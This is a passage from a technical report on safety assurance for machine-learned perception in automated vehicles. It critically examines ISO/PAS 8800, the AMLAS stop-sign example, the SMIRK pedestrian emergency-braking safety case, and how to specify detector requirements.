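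The final draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes an annex to help with evaluating an assurance argument. The annex contains an argument pattern for supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, and shows how to add assurance claim points. These mark places in a GSN diagram where the author attaches a separate argument for trusting an assumption, an inference or an item of evidence. The annex is informative, so developers do not have to use it. The clause on operation also provides for periodic re-evaluation of the argument after release.

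### Thresholds left to the developer

ISO/PAS 8800 requires pass/fail criteria for every test case of an AI component, but developers have to set the numbers themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues propose criteria for their motorway example as a proof of concept. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. It must also compute a confidence score at least five times a second.

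These limits do not fit together well. If every score counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors where the other limit allows one. The 99% limit then adds nothing. The paper also mentions a possible target for the vehicle of at most one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the rest of the system would have to prevent 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from causing an undesired event. The paper reasonably proposes comparing test results with the target and tightening the requirements if the risk is too high. But an assessor would still have to ask where the target came from, and ISO/PAS 8800 contains no figure to compare it with.

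### A stop-sign detector as a worked example

Hawkins, of the University of York, follows AMLAS's staged approach and builds the safety argument in five GSN fragments. He covers a single pass through the lifecycle and leaves out some of the specification's requirements. His example is still worth checking closely because other developers may copy its reasoning.

The detector passes the signs it finds in each frame to an object tracker, which feeds a decision component. Engineers begin at vehicle level with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. From the number of signs the car is likely to meet, they calculate how often it may miss any one of them. They also consider the frame rate, the car's maximum speed and its braking in poor conditions. This leads to three safety requirements:

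- **SR1:** The detector correctly detects stop signs on the planned path, in the right location, in 95% of frames where a sign is within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** Where there is no stop sign, the detector "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** The system places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

SR1 does not determine how many signs the car misses. At 50 km/h a car covers the last 80 metres in just under six seconds, or about 115 frames at 20 frames a second. A detector that misses 5% of frames at random will lose about six per sign, and the tracker can probably bridge these gaps. But a detector that misses one sign in twenty in every frame that shows it, perhaps because of graffiti, and detects the rest perfectly also scores 95%. If the car encounters 40 stop signs per 1,000 miles, this detector will miss two of them completely. To connect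 SR1 to the vehicle-level limit, developers need another requirement that limits consecutive misses of the same sign.

SR2 is ambiguous. It probably means that at least 99% of frames without a stop sign must be free of false detections. At 20 frames a second, the remaining 1% could produce 720 false detections an hour, which the rest of the system would have to filter out. It could also mean that the detector must not report a non-existent sign with more than 99% confidence. In that case, any number of false detections at 98% confidence would be acceptable.

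### Whether the performance score covers the safety requirements

Hawkins next translates the three requirements into machine-learning terms. MLR1 requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs, and MLR2 requires the same score across a table of conditions such as rain and fog. He acknowledges that developers must justify the MLR1 threshold by showing that it satisfies SR1 to SR3, but none of the three follows from it.

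A detector can meet MLR1 and still fail SR1. Suppose that 1,000 test frames each contain one stop sign within 80 metres, and the detector finds 900 of the signs with no false detections. Its average precision is (900 × 1 + 100 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.90, which meets MLR1. But it has found the sign in only 90% of frames, and SR1 requires 95%.

A stricter threshold would help only in part. Average precision calculated this way cannot exceed recall, so a score of 0.95 guarantees that the detector found at least 95% of the signs. However, that recall figure counts every box the detector returned, including those with very low confidence. Recall is lower at the confidence threshold the vehicle uses, which MLR1 does not specify.

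SR2 has a similar problem, because false boxes that rank below the last correct one do not affect average precision. The detector in the calculation could therefore report a low-confidence stop sign in thousands of empty frames and still score 0.90. The score also depends on how many empty frames the test set contains, while SR2 sets a rate per frame.

For SR3, developers have to relate image boxes to distances on the road. If the test counts a box as correct from an IoU of 0.5 and a stop sign is 0.75 metres wide, a correct box can sit about 0.25 metres too far to the side, which is well within the limit. Errors in distance can be much larger. A box with the right centre but only 71% of the correct width and height also has an IoU of 0.5. If the software estimated distance from box size alone, it would place a sign 80 metres away at about 113 metres. Keeping the error below 1.2 metres at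 that range would require an IoU of about 0.97. The vehicle can reduce the error by combining several frames or using other sensors, but then the evidence for SR3 has to come from that larger system.

Hawkins sees that the link to SR3 needs checking, but he describes the check in the wrong direction. He wants developers to show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement (MLR1) also violates the distance requirement (SR3). This would prove that every detector that meets SR3 also meets MLR1, but the safety argument requires that every detector that meets MLR1 also meets SR3.

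Combining the requirements at all is also a problem. Hawkins describes the threshold as an acceptable trade-off between the measures, but the car has to satisfy all of SR1, SR2 and SR3. Very accurate boxes do not compensate for missed signs. It would be simpler to record many approaches to stop signs and measure each safety requirement directly. Developers could still use mAP to compare models during training. The step from MLR1 to the safety requirements still needs justification, so it is a good place for an assurance claim point.

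### German images for British roads

Hawkins sets five data requirements. The roughly 52,000 images cover 43 classes of signs and come from German roads, although the vehicle is meant for the UK.

| Data requirement | What the developers did | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: Images represent those from the vehicle's camera | Used a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Whether the camera's mounting position matches |
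| DR2: All signs occur on UK roads | Removed German signs that the UK does not use | Whether the surroundings match |
| DR3: Every box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Trained the labellers and checked random samples | The acceptable error rate, and how much too large a box may be |
| DR4: Equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations | Merged rare wildlife signs into one class and used fewer speed-limit signs | Coverage of UK signs that German roads lack |
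| DR5: Samples for each viable combination of conditions | Added synthetic images | Which combinations are viable |

The German images are relevant to whether the detector recognises a stop sign, because both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP. They are much weaker evidence about where the sign appears and what the detector might confuse it with. British drivers keep left, so signs typically stand on the other side of the image. Developers cannot simply mirror the German images, because that would also reverse the lettering. SR2 is harder still to support, since false detections depend on British shopfronts, advertisements and other signs that a German dataset may not contain. Filtering out foreign signs does not remove these differences. A test on a modest set of British images could show whether the differences matter. Until then, the German data support claims about British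 roads only on the untested assumption that they do not.

### The 1,728 combinations

MLR2 refers to a table of six conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four settings, and ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign each have three. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across 43 sign classes. The dataset has about 52,000 images, fewer than one for each combination of conditions and sign class, and the developers reserve a fifth of the images for internal testing.

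If every class had the same number of images, there would be about 1,200 images of stop signs for 1,728 combinations. Even one image per combination would prove very little. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 5% of stop signs for one combination, testers need 59 independent signs and no misses. Testing every combination this way would take about 102,000 images, and 1,200 would be enough for only 20 combinations.

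DR5 avoids this problem by requiring samples only for each "viable" combination, but Hawkins gives no test of viability. Some exclusions are easy to defend. Developers might argue, for example, that dense fog rules out strong glare from a low sun. But they would have to exclude almost 99% of the combinations before 1,200 images could support a separate statistical claim for each one left. They might be tempted to call a combination unviable just because they have no images of it. Each exclusion therefore needs its own reason, such as a physical impossibility or a limit in the ODD that the car can enforce.

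Covering every pair of conditions, such as high rain with a badly damaged sign, would be more realistic. There are only 183 such pairs, and 1,200 well-chosen images could cover each of them many times. However, the tests might miss failures that need three conditions at once. Hawkins mentions fog with a partly hidden sign in low light as a particularly difficult case. A developer could add such triples where drivers or earlier systems have had trouble, and argue qualitatively that the remaining combinations are less critical. This is weaker than what MLR2 requires, but reviewers could at least see what the tests had covered.

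### The haze test

The developers train many candidate models, starting from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, and select one with a good balance between missed signs and false detections. People outside the development team then create a separate verification dataset, which includes extra images at the extremes of the table and in combinations that experts consider difficult. This separate test is one of the strongest parts of the example, because the selected model may have scored well by chance during selection.

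Because fog is a particular concern for the vehicle's sensors, the testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images and record where the mAP falls below the requirement. The chosen model keeps an mAP of at least 0.90 up to a haze perturbation of 0.5. Hawkins uses this result to support MLR2, along with the claim that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver.

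The result does not establish either claim. Hawkins reports no test of human drivers. He also does not relate the value of 0.5 to the four fog levels in the table, so a reader cannot tell whether the detector passes in medium or high fog. The test uses DeepCert, a tool its developers presented for image classifiers, which assign a label to a picture. Hawkins does not explain how he extended it to a detector, which also has to draw boxes.

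A rough calculation suggests how much the scale matters. Suppose a perturbation of 0.5 halves the contrast of the whole image. In real fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and a common definition of visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. Fog that halves the contrast of a sign at 80 metres then corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, the same sign keeps about 9% of its contrast, a much greater loss than the tested limit. The detector might still recognise the sign at closer range, but SR1 applies from 80 metres.

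The test is more useful for finding a limit. If high fog lies beyond 0.5, the detector meets MLR2 for only part of its inputs, and under ISO/PAS 8800 the developers must report this to the vehicle team. Hawkins mentions a suitable response, allowing the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. The car would then need a reliable fog monitor, with its own evidence in the safety case. The test varies only haze, so it provides little evidence about haze combined with rain or darkness.

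Hawkins concludes that the example's documents support a "compelling safety assurance argument". The example shows which kinds of evidence belong at each stage, but it lacks the main links between the evidence and the safety requirements. A full development would have to supply those links in later iterations.

### Criticism from 2025 and 2026

According to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026), the problem in this example occurs throughout the car industry. Many companies complete the documents that standards require and only then assemble them into a safety argument. The paper argues that accumulating evidence does not produce a sound argument. People who start with the evidence also tend to build the argument around whatever they already have, a bias that has contributed to serious incidents in aviation. ISO/PAS 8800 can be misused in this way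 because its clauses list work products that a developer can tick off, but its lifecycle does not encourage this, since the assurance argument accompanies development from the start.

Loba and colleagues recommend developing the argument together with the system. A preliminary version follows the first requirements, an interim version follows the initial design and early validation, and a version with complete evidence must exist before the vehicle enters service. With a preliminary argument, the stop-sign detector's developers would have seen the shortage before collecting any images.

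Burton, who had a leading role in the specification in 2024, has also pointed out limits in the current approach. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) find gaps that the field must close before autonomous AI systems can match the integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They identify extensions to existing methods, but expect that even a combination of them would only narrow the gaps.

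### Revision and related standards

ISO now lists the 2024 specification for revision and plans to replace it with a series of full International Standards. It registered two projects on 7 October 2026. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and the lifecycle for all types of AI. Later parts can add detailed requirements for machine learning or for newer methods, such as language models. Registration is an early step, so developers will have to work with the 2024 text for some time.

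Two technical reports, both begun in June 2026, are also in preparation. One, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, could provide more complete examples than the stop-sign detector. The other, listed as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could help in choosing scores. Neither can set a binding threshold, because technical reports contain information rather than requirements.

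ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the safety of automated driving systems as a whole, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. The American standard UL 4600 puts more emphasis on the safety case. Loba and colleagues cite the view that developers can read ISO 26262 as leaving the safety case until just before deployment, while UL 4600 can make it the basis of the whole development.

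### The legal demand for safety cases

Loba and colleagues report that international regulation also requires a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles. Type approval is the procedure by which authorities in the EU, and in other countries that apply UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) vehicle regulations, approve a model before it goes on sale. They add that courts may examine the argument again after an accident, and that a good one can reduce a manufacturer's risk under product liability law. They also criticise the regulations for using different notions of safety.

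Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Developers still have to translate this standard into limits for each component, such as how many stop signs a camera may miss. For the fog claim in Hawkins's example, they would first have to measure how well competent drivers spot stop signs in the same fog.

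## SMIRK, a complete published case for emergency braking in a simulator

SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a simulator. A Swedish group of companies and research institutes released it in 2022 with its source code, data, test results and a full safety case for the learned component. The team believes this is the first complete and open safety case for machine learning in a driver-assistance system. Unlike Hawkins's stop-sign detector, which is only an illustration, SMIRK has been built, so readers can check the safety case's claims against measured results.

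### The six stages of AMLAS

The team followed York's AMLAS process. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a GSN argument pattern that developers fill in with details of their component and evidence. The six completed arguments link into one safety case. Across the stages, developers use or produce 34 artefacts, labelled A to HH, including requirements, datasets, logs, the trained model and the arguments.

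| Stage | Main work | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Allocate safety requirements to the learned component | Hazard analysis |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements and validate these | Formal inspection of the specification |
| 3. Data | Specify, generate and check three datasets | Scripts that generate the scenes |
| 4. Model learning | Train the model and test it internally | Development log |
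| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers have not seen | Results on 208,884 images |
| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system | Simulated drives |

The stages run alongside development, and a failed test can send developers back to the data or the requirements. Verification has to be independent because if the people who train the model could see the verification data, they might improve its performance on particular images without fixing the underlying weakness.

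AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its first argument assumes that engineers have identified the right safety requirements for the whole system. Its verification argument includes a claim that the test platform sufficiently represents the platform on which the component will operate, but Hawkins and colleagues leave this claim undeveloped. The claim is trivial for SMIRK, which operates in the same simulator where the team tested it, but it could be the hardest claim to support for a car on a real road.

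### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK goes through five steps before it brakes:

1. A radar detects an object. Software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If the time is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector that the team trained to find pedestrians.
3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles those in the training data.
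4. A set of rules checks whether the result is physically plausible. Pedestrians do not fly, for example.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes with full force.

The team calls the third and fourth steps a safety cage. When the cage rejects an object, SMIRK does not brake and leaves the driver in control.

The autoencoder works like the one Valeo tested in KI Absicherung. A large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar input. SMIRK's engineers first gave it whole images. This looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a single strange object changed the error too little. They then cut out the detected object and stretched it to a standard shape, which worked better than the two other crops they tried.

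The team chose a narrow ODD with ideal conditions so that it could finish a whole safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

### A limit taken from an example

The hazard analysis identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may die, although the driver can usually still brake. The second is that SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team developed six performance requirements and four robustness requirements from these hazards.

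One requirement is that the detector identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. The distance makes sense, since a car at 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The percentage has a weaker basis. The team took it from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues use it to illustrate a performance requirement and state that their examples serve only to clarify. The SMIRK team then confirmed in a feasibility analysis and system tests that the figure worked for its system, which shows that it is achievable but not that it is strict enough. The other evidence for the requirements is a formal inspection by the project's own partners. The specification does not derive the 93% from an acceptable accident rate, so it has the same gap as the stop-sign example.

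### Eight human figures and five shapes

All the images come from ESI Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator. The team found eight suitable human figures in its catalogue and used each in the same 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. In most, the figure crosses the road from the left or right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the rest, it walks along the road, towards the car or away from it. Another 100 scenarios show simple shapes crossing the road, to test whether SMIRK would brake for objects that aren't pedestrians. The car stood still in all of these scenarios. The simulator labels every pixel itself, so the team needed no annotators.

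The team kept the figures and shapes in the three datasets separate:

| Dataset | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

This design is sound because the scenes vary so little that a random split would have tested the network on figures it had practically memorised. Semcon led the model's development, and engineers from another company, Infotiv, who had taken no part in development, carried out the verification.

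### Results on the verification images

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* reports these results for the 208,884 verification images:

| Measure | Limit in the test | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
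| Five-frame windows with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector's median error in locating pedestrians was 1 cm and its largest was 12.8 cm, within the limit of 50 cm. The verification team concluded that SMIRK meets all its requirements, although it meets the one on false positives only with the autoencoder.

The first row understates the detector's performance. The team divided the number of pedestrians detected by the number of all images in range, including 5,880 with no pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%. The detector found 99.9% of the pedestrians present when used alone and 98.0% when used with the autoencoder.

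The false-positive rate depends just as much on the mix of images, but here the mix makes the detector look better. Subtracting the images of the three human figures from the total leaves about 1,000 images from the shape scenarios, and on these the detector alone produced 456 false positives. The overall rate is low mainly because fewer than 1 in 200 images come from a shape scenario. The developers had set the confidence threshold to give a rate of 0.1% on their validation images, where the only shape was the cylinder. The rate rose to 0.42% on the internal test images, which included spheres and cones, so learning to ignore cylinders had evidently not taught the network to ignore other objects.

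The autoencoder then rejected every shape that the detector had mistaken for a pedestrian. This is strong evidence that the safety cage works as intended within the simulator.

### The construction worker

The autoencoder removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, but it also discarded 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians, about nine for every false positive removed. All 2,762 were within 50 metres of the car, where there is the least time to react.

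The autoencoder rejected 13 detections of the woman, 203 of the child and 2,546 of the man. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker. The three figures walked the same routes, so each appears in roughly 29,000 images within 50 metres. The autoencoder therefore rejected the worker in almost 9% of his images at that range. On the internal test data, whose two figures wore more ordinary clothes, it rejected only 21 detections in total.

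A likely explanation is that the worker's clothes differ from anything in the development data. The autoencoder measures whether an object is unfamiliar, so a person can register as just as unfamiliar as a pyramid. SMIRK meets the 7% limit on misses, which applies to all pedestrians together. But it must also meet a robustness requirement to identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their appearance. If the 7% limit applied to each figure separately, the worker would exceed it. The team identified children as the most troublesome group and showed that SMIRK meets the limits for them, but the worker was a more serious problem within the ODD.

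The rejections also came in runs. The requirement on consecutive images allows one miss in five frames, but with the autoencoder the number of windows with two or more misses rose from 201 to 3,499. SMIRK's design makes such runs more likely, because an object that the cage rejects once stays rejected in every later frame. This is reasonable for a pyramid, but wrongly rejecting a person once can prevent SMIRK from braking at all.

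This requirement is also the one exception to the team's conclusion. The specification requires that 99% of windows contain no more than one miss, so 1% may fail, but the team tested against a limit of 3%. With the autoencoder, 2.3% of windows fail, which meets the test's limit but not the specification's. The detector alone would meet the specification but fail on false positives. This sub-claim remains open until the team corrects one of the two limits or improves the autoencoder.

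### Children, partly visible people and short distances

Within 80 metres, SMIRK with the autoencoder found 99.4% of the images of the child. The team calculated this figure only over images containing a child, so it is comparable to the 98.0% for all pedestrians, not the 94.4%. Beyond 80 metres, which the requirements do not cover, SMIRK found only 76%, because a distant child fills very few pixels.

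SMIRK detected people less reliably at the edge of the image, where only part of the body is visible. With the autoencoder, it missed 22% of them. This group has only 1,031 verification images, so it barely affects the averages, but it includes the moment when someone steps into view from the roadside. The team recorded the weakness as expected. Whether it matters depends on how soon the whole body comes into view, which single-image scores don't measure.

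The autoencoder was unreliable at close range. On the development data, its reconstruction errors for cylinders and pedestrians overlapped, which the team attributed to a lack of close-up training images. The team therefore switched the autoencoder off for objects less than 10 metres away. At 70 km/h this hardly matters, because the car covers that distance in half a second. At low speed, however, an unfamiliar object that first appears within 10 metres could cause ghost braking, and only the rules would be left to prevent it.

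### Two collisions in 25 drives

The team then tested the complete system in simulated drives. Combining three starting positions, three distances, six figures, three walking speeds, five directions and three car speeds gives 2,430 possible scenarios with pedestrians. The team chose 25 that together cover every pair of values, and added 13 scenarios with shapes instead of pedestrians. It also repeated each of these with all numerical values altered at random by up to 10%.

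SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, avoiding a collision in 23, and never braked for a shape. The detector took at most 52 milliseconds per image, against a limit of 100. All 25 drives count as passed, including the two with collisions, because the requirement is only that SMIRK starts to brake when a collision is imminent. That is partly reasonable, since no braking system can prevent every collision. But the requirement sets no limit on impact speed, so the car could hit a pedestrian at almost full speed and still pass.

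In one collision, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards it, and it hit her at 15.99 m/s. A car braking at 8 m/s², a typical value for a dry road, would have slowed to about 3 m/s before the impact, so braking must have had almost no time to take effect. The team measured no delay between the radar's warning and the start of braking in any drive, but this measurement would not reveal a warning that came too late. In the other collision, the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s, although 15 metres should have been enough for it to stop. In both cases, an assessor would have to examine the radar and the brakes as well as the detector.

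The radar is a weak point of the simulation. The team gave all pedestrians the same radar signature and all shapes a simple spherical one, and acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

The drives offer some reassurance about the construction worker, because SMIRK braked for him in all four of his scenarios and in the four altered versions. But if the rejections were concentrated in a tenth of his walks, there would still be a 43% chance that none of the eight drives included one of those walks.

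### What three figures can show

Inside the simulator, the evidence shows that SMIRK meets most of its requirements. Only the eight figures in the catalogue can appear on the road, so they are the entire population, and three of them are a fair share of it. The assumption that test conditions match operating conditions also holds.

The same evidence is very weak outside the simulator. The 208,884 images show only three bodies on the same set of routes, and many were taken only a tenth of a second apart. For a claim about pedestrians in general, the sample size is closer to three. Even if SMIRK had handled all three perfectly, and they had been a random sample of real people, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of people it fails on would be 63%. The catalogue's only child is a boy, and its only road worker is a man. The specification excludes people who sit or lie on the road.

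The evidence on ghost braking is even narrower, and the team names this as one of its main lessons. Nothing appears in a simulated scene unless somebody has scripted it. On a real country road, a camera would record unplanned gateposts, bins, animals and shadows, and a network trained on real images learns to ignore many of these. The images given to SMIRK's network contained grass, sky, moving clouds and a few cylinders. The team found that without the cylinders, the detector could not tell pedestrians from other shapes at all. It considers how to specify such negative examples for synthetic data an open question.

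The verification data could have been harder even within the simulator. In the journal version of AMLAS, Paterson and colleagues recommend that testers collect verification data with an adversarial mindset and include more of the realistic cases likely to cause problems. SMIRK's testers used new figures and shapes but put them through the same scenarios the developers had used.

### False positives and fear of liability

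A second lesson is that a count of the detector's false positives can overstate how often the car would brake wrongly. In one test image, the simulator's label included what was probably a single pixel of the pedestrian far below the visible arm, which made the labelled box much too large. The detector drew a smaller box around the visible part. The IoU was only 0.3, so the result counted as a false positive, although braking would have been right. New team members found this hard to accept, and the paper quotes the question "how can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?" To keep the two ideas separate, the team now uses "false positive" only for the detector's score and "ghost braking" for the hazard.

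The project's companies were also very reluctant to be named anywhere that might suggest liability, and the team warns that legal discussions can halt a research project. The team therefore removed most of the details of which partner contributed what, and added a disclaimer that SMIRK is only for simulators and that users bear all the risk. It accepts that removing these details weakens the validity of its work. To confirm that the testers were independent, an assessor needs to know who did what. If companies hesitate to put their names to a simulator-only demonstrator, they are unlikely to publish the safety case for a product.

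### Later work on AMLAS

Paterson and colleagues cite SMIRK as independent evidence of the benefits and limits of AMLAS. The case shows that a team other than the inventors can follow the process from beginning to end, though the result was a large document even for this minimal ODD. Whether following the process makes a detector safe remains unproven. The published results include the problem with the construction worker, but none of the six arguments required the team to set a limit for each figure.

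The driving example in the journal version is the same stop-sign detector that Hawkins later used for ISO/PAS 8800. In the journal version, SR2 clearly limits the probability of a false detection to less than 1% per frame, which resolves an ambiguity in the later document. It also describes its plot of performance in fog, with the limit at 0.5, as illustrative, which suggests that the same value in the later document is not a measurement either.

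The example goes further than SMIRK on deployment. The car's computer needs a lighter software library than the one used for training, and this library stores the network's weights less precisely. The detector may then perform worse, so engineers have to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware. The same issue would arise for SMIRK, because the team wrote it in Python and would have to rewrite it in another language for a real vehicle. The journal version reorganises the last stage of AMLAS around a log of such deployment assumptions, and there are now 36 artefacts, lettered up to JJ.

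Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics for safety requirements, how to justify data requirements from a safety perspective, and how to monitor whether the evidence stays valid during operation. SMIRK's borrowed 93% is an example of the first. The York researchers have also produced guidance called SACE, which covers the whole system in its environment. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages that produce a safety case for the complete system, one level above the AMLAS case for the component.

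Outside the car industry, researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients and to one that raises wildfire alerts. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, 2026) aligns the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS and sets stricter requirements when there is less human supervision. An application to prostate cancer diagnosis, which Paterson and colleagues describe as in clinical use, shows why a case needs revision after release. During deployment, the developers found hazards they had missed during design. In one, the system correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, and they had to return to the hazard analysis from the first stage.

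## Specifying what a pedestrian detector must do

SMIRK's developers showed that their detector met most of its requirements, but they had taken the central figure of 93% from an example. Every assurance case for perception depends on the claim that the detector's requirements are right and complete. If they are not, a detector can pass all its tests and still be dangerous.

### The semantic gap

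The public expects an automated car not to hit people, but a network learns from labelled images by reducing a loss function, a formula that measures how far its output deviates from the labels. The formula doesn't account for whether the car is about to hit the person in the image unless developers add that.

Safety engineers use the term "semantic gap" for the difficulty of turning social and legal expectations, which are often unspoken, into complete and consistent technical requirements. The gap is especially wide for learned perception, which has no complete specification and must work on complex, unpredictable roads. The gap can also leave responsibility unclear. If nobody decided whether the detector had to find a person lying in the road, it is hard to say who is at fault when the car hits one.

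### A safety contract for pedestrians

KI Absicherung's researchers published an example safety contract for a pedestrian detector but did not present the contract as complete. It covers all urban situations in which pedestrians could be within range of the car's sensors.

| Part of the contract | Content |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Safety-relevant pedestrians are 50 to 250 cm in size and 3 to 50 metres away |
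| Guarantee on position | The box is within 20 cm of the ground truth in each frame |
| Guarantee on detection | The detector finds every pedestrian if other objects hide less than 50% of the person |
| Guarantee on confidence | The score for a successful classification is at least 70% in each frame |

The assumptions limit what the detector's developers have to prove, but they do not make the excluded cases safe. A toddler two metres in front of a stationary car is outside the contract, although the car could kill the child by moving off. The contract also excludes a child who is 60% hidden behind a parked car and, if "size" means height above the road, most people lying down. The vehicle's designers can add a short-range sensor or make the car slow down beside parked cars, but only if they know about these exclusions.

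The guarantee on position is also harder to meet than it looks. If the camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and covers about 56 degrees, a sideways error of 20 cm at 50 metres corresponds to about five pixels, and a detector might achieve that accuracy. But an adult at that distance is only about 41 pixels tall. If the software estimates distance from height, an error of one pixel shifts the estimate by more than a metre. The contract does not specify whether the 20 cm limit applies to distance as well as sideways position.

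### Every word of a requirement needs a decision

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) derive requirements for a single situation, in which an automated car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a British road in daylight and must stop if somebody is crossing. To keep the example simple, they assume that people cross only at the crossing.

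The first requirement, RQ1, is that when the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The table gives the interpretation of each part.

| Wording | Decision | Not settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | Distance for a comfortable stop from 60 km/h | Whether this includes time to react |
| Identify | At most one miss in five frames | Whether the limit applies to every five frames or on average |
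| Pedestrians | Types of people who may use British crossings | Which types these are |
| Close to the crossing | Within one metre | People who reach the crossing while the car approaches |
| Correct position | Within 50 cm | Why 50 cm is a sufficient margin |
| No mention of occlusion | Data must include partly hidden people | How much of a person must be visible |

The figure of 50 metres does not follow from the reason given. Gauerhof and colleagues assume that comfortable braking on a damp road reduces speed by about 20 km/h per second. At that rate, a car travelling at 60 km/h stops in three seconds and 25 metres. The other 25 metres could allow for a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. Alternatively, the figure could be based on gentler braking of 10 km/h per second, which takes 50 metres with no allowance for reaction time. Gentle braking plus a 1.5-second reaction time would take 75 metres,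 so a reviewer has to know which calculation the developers intended.

They describe the rule about people within one metre as conservative, since some of these people will not cross, but it is not conservative about anyone farther away. At 60 km/h the car takes three seconds to travel 50 metres, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers 4.2 metres in that time. Somebody three metres from the crossing could be on it when the car arrives. The tolerance for position adds to the problem, because the detector may place a person 80 cm from the crossing at 1.3 metres, where the car would ignore them. The car can check again as it gets closer, but RQ1 applies only at the 50-metre point.

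The limit of one miss in five frames improves on the stop-sign requirements, which set no limit on consecutive misses. Gauerhof and colleagues justify it by the car's limited computing power and by the next component, which ignores changes that last a single frame. But this reasoning works only if the limit applies to every run of five frames, which is how SMIRK's testers interpreted a similar rule. If the limit were an average over a five-second approach at 30 frames a second, the detector could miss the pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames, or for a full second.

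"Pedestrian" may be the hardest word to define. Developers have to decide whether it includes wheelchair users, children in buggies and people pushing bicycles, and give annotators the same definition, since annotators often disagree about who is a pedestrian. RQ1 also needs a counterpart that limits false detections, because a detector that reported a pedestrian at every crossing would satisfy it. Gauerhof and colleagues deliberately leave out the requirement not to stop unnecessarily.

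### Checking the requirements against a public dataset

Gauerhof and colleagues also wrote 14 requirements for the data and checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against them. They found that JAAD clearly met only two, those on image format and camera position. The videos show no British crossings and no fog. They include children and a man pushing a buggy, but nobody with a disability, nobody carrying an umbrella and no variety of skin colours. Most pedestrians are much closer than 50 metres.

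Explicit requirements are useful here because a single test score would not have revealed these gaps. However, one of the two positive results is doubtful. The image format requirement exists because lenses differ in distortion and other properties, but Gauerhof and colleagues accepted the data because the image resolution was compatible.

They then trained a detector on JAAD and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-positive rates. For fully visible people, the miss rate was 8% at heights of 100 to 200 pixels and 47% at 50 to 75 pixels. The test excluded anyone under 50 pixels tall. An adult 50 metres from the camera in the earlier calculation would appear shorter than that, so such a test would omit the people RQ1 is about. RQ1 also sets no maximum for this miss rate, so even a much better result would not have shown that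 the detector met RQ1.

### Why average scores make poor requirements

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) objects to simply requiring a high mAP, which would let developers avoid many of these decisions, because a mAP score establishes safety only if it is perfect. The best detectors at the time reached 78.5% on COCO, a widely used image benchmark.

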